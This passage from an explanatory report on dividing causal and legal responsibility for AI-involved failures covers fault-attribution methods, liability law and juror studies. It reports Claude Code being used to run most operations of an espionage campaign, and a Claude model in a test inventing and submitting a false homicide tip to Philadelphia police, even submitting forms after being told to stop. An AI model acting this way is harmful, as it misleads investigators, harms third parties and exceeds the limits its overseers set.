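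For the payment case, the earlier calculations would let the investigator report that the agent's error accounts for 48–55% of the probability of harm, the cursory review for 31–39% and the incomplete instruction for 6–21%. The report should also state three limits:

- The comparison is with code that doesn't contain the error, and another baseline could roughly halve the agent's share.
- The ranges reflect uncertainty about just one of the probabilities.
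- Nobody has yet tested the first engineer's editing or the missing test, and including them would change all the shares.

A reader could then conclude that, of the three tested causes, the review probably mattered more than the instruction, but could not conclude that the agent deserves half the blame.

### Asking a model to find the fault

Logs of several agents working together can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using a language model to find the fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

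The experts looked for the decisive error in each run. A step is a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

If this rule were applied to people as well as agents, it would select the first engineer's instruction in the payment case. That instruction was the earliest error, and a complete instruction followed by correct work would have prevented the double charges. But the instruction's Shapley share was only 13%. Choosing the earliest error gives a programmer a sensible place to start repairs, but it doesn't show how much the later errors contributed.

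The table compares the best automated results with random guessing, averaged over Zhang and colleagues' test conditions.

| Task | Best method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent that made the decisive error | 53.5% | About 21% |
| Name the exact step | 14.2% | About 12% |

Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

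The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across one system's failures, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, but an investigator couldn't use it to settle a single case.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, didn't do consistently better. All three models are now old, and current ones may be much more accurate. Results from later tools such as ReplayRCA aren't comparable with the 14.2%, because they rerun the work instead of only reading the log.

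### The AI share of an espionage campaign

Some investigators publish a percentage for the AI's share of the work without explaining how they calculated it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code. Anthropic said AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the operations, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

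Anthropic's own accounts differ on what the percentage measures. The full report gives it as a share of tactical operations, while Anthropic's shorter announcement and The Decoder's coverage give it as a share of the whole campaign. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) describes it as a share of the "intrusion lifecycle". A campaign also includes choosing the targets and deciding what to do with the stolen information, which may involve few operations but a lot of human judgment.

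The AI's share of operations depends on what counts as an operation. Suppose the AI did 400 tasks and people did 100, which gives the AI 80%. If the AI attempted each of its tasks twice, people attempted theirs once, and every attempt counts, the AI's share is 800 out of 900, or 89%. The whole range from 80 to 90% could come from how investigators count repeated attempts.

Anthropic could also see what the group did with Claude much more easily than what it did elsewhere. If people did another 100 tasks without Claude, the AI's share in the first count would fall from 80% to 67%.

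The percentage describes who carried out the work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button and little human interaction afterwards. But if a person could have stopped an attack at any of the decision points, that person's counterfactual contribution was 100%, however few operations they performed. Claude's counterfactual contribution depends on what the group would have done without Claude. The group might have attacked fewer organisations, used another model or hired more people, and investigators can't tell which from a count of operations.

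PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. A common complaint was that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for other security teams to check its account. Even if every event happened as Anthropic described, the 80-90% figure would be hard to interpret, because nobody outside the company could repeat the count.

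### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The records are much clearer in a smaller incident. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented sighting to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

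Anthropic's records contained the wording of the tip and the model's instructions. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. After Anthropic told the police, the police found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The two sets of records left little room for dispute about what the model had sent or where the tip had gone.

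The model's reason for inventing a witness is less certain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case as Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says this view may change. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page didn't describe a suspect. That would fit generic example text, but it doesn't prove Anthropic's explanation.

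Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the 72 days to the order in which Anthropic reviewed old test transcripts, starting in July with cybersecurity tests and ending with supposedly lower-risk ones. The notification email to the police had gone to spam, and no person there had reviewed the tip.

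The nine days are harder to explain. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police say Anthropic had already stopped the test on the day it found the tip. The police also say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October.

Keeping transcripts was essential, since a 30-day retention limit would have erased this one by mid-August. Someone also has to search them. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

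Anthropic could have prevented the tip, whatever the model did, by keeping the test off the live internet. A ban on submitting forms might also have worked, but it would have been less reliable. In a related test, the model was told to stop before the final step and still submitted the form several times. Blaming only the model would therefore overlook the company's decision to let it act on real websites, and blaming only whoever wrote the instructions would put one employee in the moral crumple zone. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

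The company also built a tool that blocked all the reported cases in a test, but this is limited evidence because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

Nobody has established how close the tip came to causing harm. The police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but the spam filter had stopped the email before anyone read it. Officials didn't explain why the filter caught it. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, and a tip with both filled in might have reached a detective.

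## Dividing liability between people, companies and their AI systems

An investigator can attribute a share of a failure to an AI system, but a court can't make the system pay damages. AI systems aren't legal persons, so nobody can sue them, and they own nothing to pay with. A court has to assign the AI's share of the liability to the system's developer, its deployer, an employer or a user.

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its website's chatbot, which had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. California has ruled out this defence by statute since January 2026. A defendant there who developed, modified or used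 an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that another person or company was partly at fault.

### Grounds for making someone pay

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and caused the harm as a result. In the payment case, the second engineer's 40-second approval is an obvious candidate for a failure to take reasonable care.

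The customers wouldn't need to sue that engineer, because the shop, as the employer, is liable for both engineers' negligence at work. The shop could also be negligent itself, for example because it set no minimum review time. A coding agent isn't an employee, so employer liability doesn't automatically make the shop liable for the agent's error.

Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use for a defect. A product can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without that design.

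The second test resembles an ablation, with the alternative design as the baseline. Florida law also restricts the baseline, because a court must judge the product by the state of the art when the company made it. A coding agent made in 2024 would not be defective merely because agents made in 2026 test for duplicate charges.

In the payment case, the customers' losses are purely financial, and many US courts leave such losses to contract law rather than allow negligence or product liability claims. The customers would probably demand refunds from the shop under their contract with it. The sums below apply only if a court also allows the negligence and product liability claims.

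### Dividing 100,000 dollars

Suppose the double charges cost customers $100,000, and the court adopts the Shapley shares from the reruns: 52% for the agent's error, 35% for the cursory review and 13% for the incomplete instruction. The shop employs both engineers, so it is liable for the last two shares, which total 48%. Suppose also that the agent's developer is liable for the agent's error.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint liability, each owes the whole amount, and the customers can collect it from either, but not twice. A defendant that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the other. The difference matters most if one defendant has no money.

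| Rule | Both can pay | The developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Developer pays $52,000, shop pays $48,000 | Shop pays $48,000, customers lose $52,000 |
| Joint liability | Customers collect $100,000 from either or both | Shop pays $100,000 |

If the court also holds the shop responsible for the agent, because the shop chose to let it write payment code, the shop owes $100,000 under either rule.

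Claimants can also be at fault. Suppose the shop refunds its customers and sues the developer for the $100,000. Under comparative fault, the court reduces the award by the shop's own 48% share of the fault, so the shop recovers $52,000. But most US states give nothing to a claimant who bears more than half the fault. The agent's share could be as low as 48%, a difference of four percentage points that is well within the measurement error. The shop would then bear 52% of the fault and recover nothing.

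### Why a court's shares can differ from causal ones

Courts don't have to adopt shares like these. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, lists two kinds of factor for dividing responsibility: how strongly each party's conduct is connected to the harm, and the nature of that conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk or didn't care about it. Reruns provide evidence only about how strongly the conduct is connected to the harm.

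Rerunning the work would give 52% regardless of what the agent's developer knew or told customers, but a jury could take both into account. If the developer had known for months that the agent wrote retries that charged people twice, and had told nobody, a jury could reasonably assign the developer 80% of the fault. If the manual had told customers never to use the agent's payment code without a test for duplicates, a jury might assign the developer 20%.

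A claimant also has to prove causation before liability can be divided, and civil courts generally require causation to be more likely than not. In the loan example, the trial showed a probability of necessity of at least 27%, which wouldn't be enough by itself for one refused applicant to win.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

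In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. The table shows how the percentages divided the compensatory damages, in millions of dollars.

| | Angulo | Benavides's side | Total |
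|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages | 70.0 | 59.0 | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33% | 23.1 | 19.5 | 42.6 |
| McGee's 67% | 46.9 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla owes only the amount in the second row. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to $243 million.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault may also affect the punitive damages. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) describes a dispute over an agreement to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla counts only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. The victims count the full $129 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award unchanged. On Tesla's reading, each extra percentage point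 of fault would have cost the company about $5.2 million, with $1.3 million in compensatory and $3.9 million in punitive damages.

Jurors settled on the 33% after hearing competing accounts of what would have prevented the crash; nobody measured it. The victims' lawyers proposed three alternative designs: software that limits Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

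Tesla's lawyer also argued that the dropped phone was the only cause, because McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. Those trips show that the phone made a difference, but not whether a different car would also have changed the outcome. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake.

### The missing crash data

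Evidence about the car's part in the crash nearly didn't reach the jury. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot", a package of data on what its systems detected and did. The victims' lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023, but Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

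The Spokesman-Review reported that the data showed exactly what the cameras had detected, including Benavides. The victims' lawyers also contended that other logs would prove the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, that is about four seconds before impact.

They accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. In *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Tesla had possessed the data all along but had negligently, rather than deliberately, failed to produce it. She refused to declare Tesla the loser or treat the defect as proven, but she ordered the company to reimburse the other side's related legal and expert costs.

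At the trial, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. In its request for a new trial, Tesla said this argument had inflamed the jury, and quoted one of the victims' expert witnesses, who had told the press she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, several business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal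 as pending, so the $243 million award is not final.

The victims in this case were bystanders, which made it easier for them to recover money. According to Marquette University Law School, if a driver had sued Tesla and the jury had divided fault the same way, the driver would have received nothing in most states.

Few juries have divided fault between a driver and a driver-assistance system, because Tesla has usually settled. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports one such settlement, over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S hit a parked fire truck and the car's driver died. The terms are confidential, so other courts can't see how the parties divided responsibility.

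### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so an AI developer can be liable as a manufacturer without having been negligent.

Several companies can be liable for the same defect, including the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. If more than one company is liable, they are liable jointly. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else contributed to the harm, although the victim's own fault can reduce it.

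Under these rules, a bystander in a crash like the one in Key Largo could claim full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, however reckless the driver was. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Based on the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensatory damages instead of $42.6 million. But the directive provides no punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for injuries.

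The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
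- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. When a case is technically very complex, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

None of this would help the shop's customers, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If the same agent had written faulty software for a home heater that then started a fire, the family could claim for the damage to their home.

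The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue over AI on the basis of fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses money because of a company's careless use of AI therefore still depends mainly on national law.

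### US bills and rulings

US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

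Another bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would move liability towards the user. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, provided the developers publish information about how their systems work. The professionals would remain responsible for their own decisions. If a doctor followed a wrong recommendation, finding that the AI had a 50% causal share might then not change what the developer owed.

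A developer can also be liable for decisions its customers make with its system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software.

### How people assign blame

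Jurors decide many of these cases, so their intuitions about AI can influence who pays. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the US to read versions of a story about an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. The versions differed in who had chosen the goal and the method. Participants rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

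| What the user and the AI chose | AI's rating | User's rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

The payment case is closest to the second row, because the engineer asked for retries and the agent decided how to write them. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

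Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants rated the person above 90 and the AI below 30. When the instruction specified hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

In another version, a developer had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. When the AI chose the method, the developer's rating was about as high as the AI's. The user's rating fell from 51 to about 38, while the AI's didn't change significantly.

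Converting these ratings into shares would be misleading. With only a user and an AI, the AI has 61% of the combined ratings in the second row. With the developer included, it has about 38%, mostly because there is one more party to rate. The experiments also used an invented crime and participants who had nothing at stake. Carro and Lagnado note that people in earlier studies blamed the AI more than the human in some settings and less in others.

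Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common kind of lawsuit in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were 79% and 64%. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient.

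The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but the AI's correct answer made the mistake look easier to avoid. A doctor who worries about lawsuits may therefore follow an AI even when their own judgment is better. In a later study by the same group, jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result than when the radiologist had read it once, with the AI's result available. Recording a first decision before seeing the AI's result helps researchers measure the AI's influence, and it may also protect the person who made the decision.

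### Copyright and patents

A court can divide damages by percentage, but it can't give someone 40% of a copyright for writing 40% of a text. Copyright and patent offices ask whether a human contribution passes a threshold.

US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work with an AI as its only author doesn't qualify, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that people who only write prompts don't have enough control over the output of current systems to count as its authors. People can still have copyright in text they wrote, in sufficiently creative edits, and in an original selection or arrangement of AI material.

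Effort doesn't count towards the threshold for copyright. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney. In 2023, the Copyright Office refused to register it because Allen wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. A measure of informational share might credit Allen with a good deal of the image, but it wouldn't show whether he had determined what the image looked like.

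In the payment change, the engineer could claim copyright in the 50 new lines, if they are original enough, and perhaps in some of the edits. The agent's 120 untouched lines would have no copyright of their own. A log that separates the new, edited and untouched lines is therefore more useful here than a percentage for the whole change.

In the US, an AI can't be an inventor. To get a patent, a person must have conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told applicants to use its test for joint inventors, which requires each person named to have contributed significantly. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention.

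This change makes a graded measurement of the AI's contribution less relevant. An inventor who had the complete idea can use AI for all the remaining work and still be the inventor. Someone who asks an AI for a solution and recognises that the answer is good may not have conceived anything, even after months of testing it.

### For and against measured shares in court

The best argument for using graded attributions in liability cases is that courts already divide fault by percentage, often with very little evidence. The jurors in Miami had to assign Tesla a percentage of the fault. Simulating the crash with and without each of the three proposed designs would have given them better evidence about the car's part. Experiments on review conditions could also protect people in the moral crumple zone, such as the second engineer. The shop pays for the cursory review either way, but the results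 might matter to a court deciding whether the engineer should lose their job.

The most common objection is false precision. In the payment case, a different baseline cut the agent's share from 52% to 27%, which would move about $25,000 from one company to the other. Each company could hire an expert who picks the baseline that favors it, and both experts could do the arithmetic correctly. Results for several baselines are more useful to the court than a single percentage, because the court can then decide which baseline fits the defendant's duties.

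Measuring shares can also discourage companies from keeping records. If a log could be used to prove that an agent caused 52% of a loss, a developer might prefer not to have one. US federal courts can punish a company for losing electronic evidence that it had a duty to preserve, but a company that never recorded anything may have no lost evidence to be punished for. The harshest penalties also require an intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. In *Benavides*, Tesla avoided them even though it had the data, because the judge found no bad faith.

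The EU's directive deals with only part of this problem. A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. But if a product lacks a logging function required by law, such as the one the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the court can presume that the product was defective. Ordinary coding agents aren't subject to this logging requirement. A court could discourage gaps in their records by resolving uncertainty against the party that could easily have kept the records. For example, if the surviving evidence puts the agent's share between 40% and 70%, and the developer had turned off logging, the court would use 70%.

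The third objection is that dividing responsibility into shares can dilute it. Carro and Lagnado found some evidence of this when they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. A company could exploit this by presenting its system to a jury as the work of many suppliers.

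Measured shares are safest to use when companies divide the cost among themselves after the victim has been paid. Under several liability, the shop's customers bear the risk that the developer is bankrupt or that an expert has overstated the developer's share. Under joint liability, they can collect the full $100,000 from the shop, and an error in the 52% affects only how much the shop can recover from the developer.
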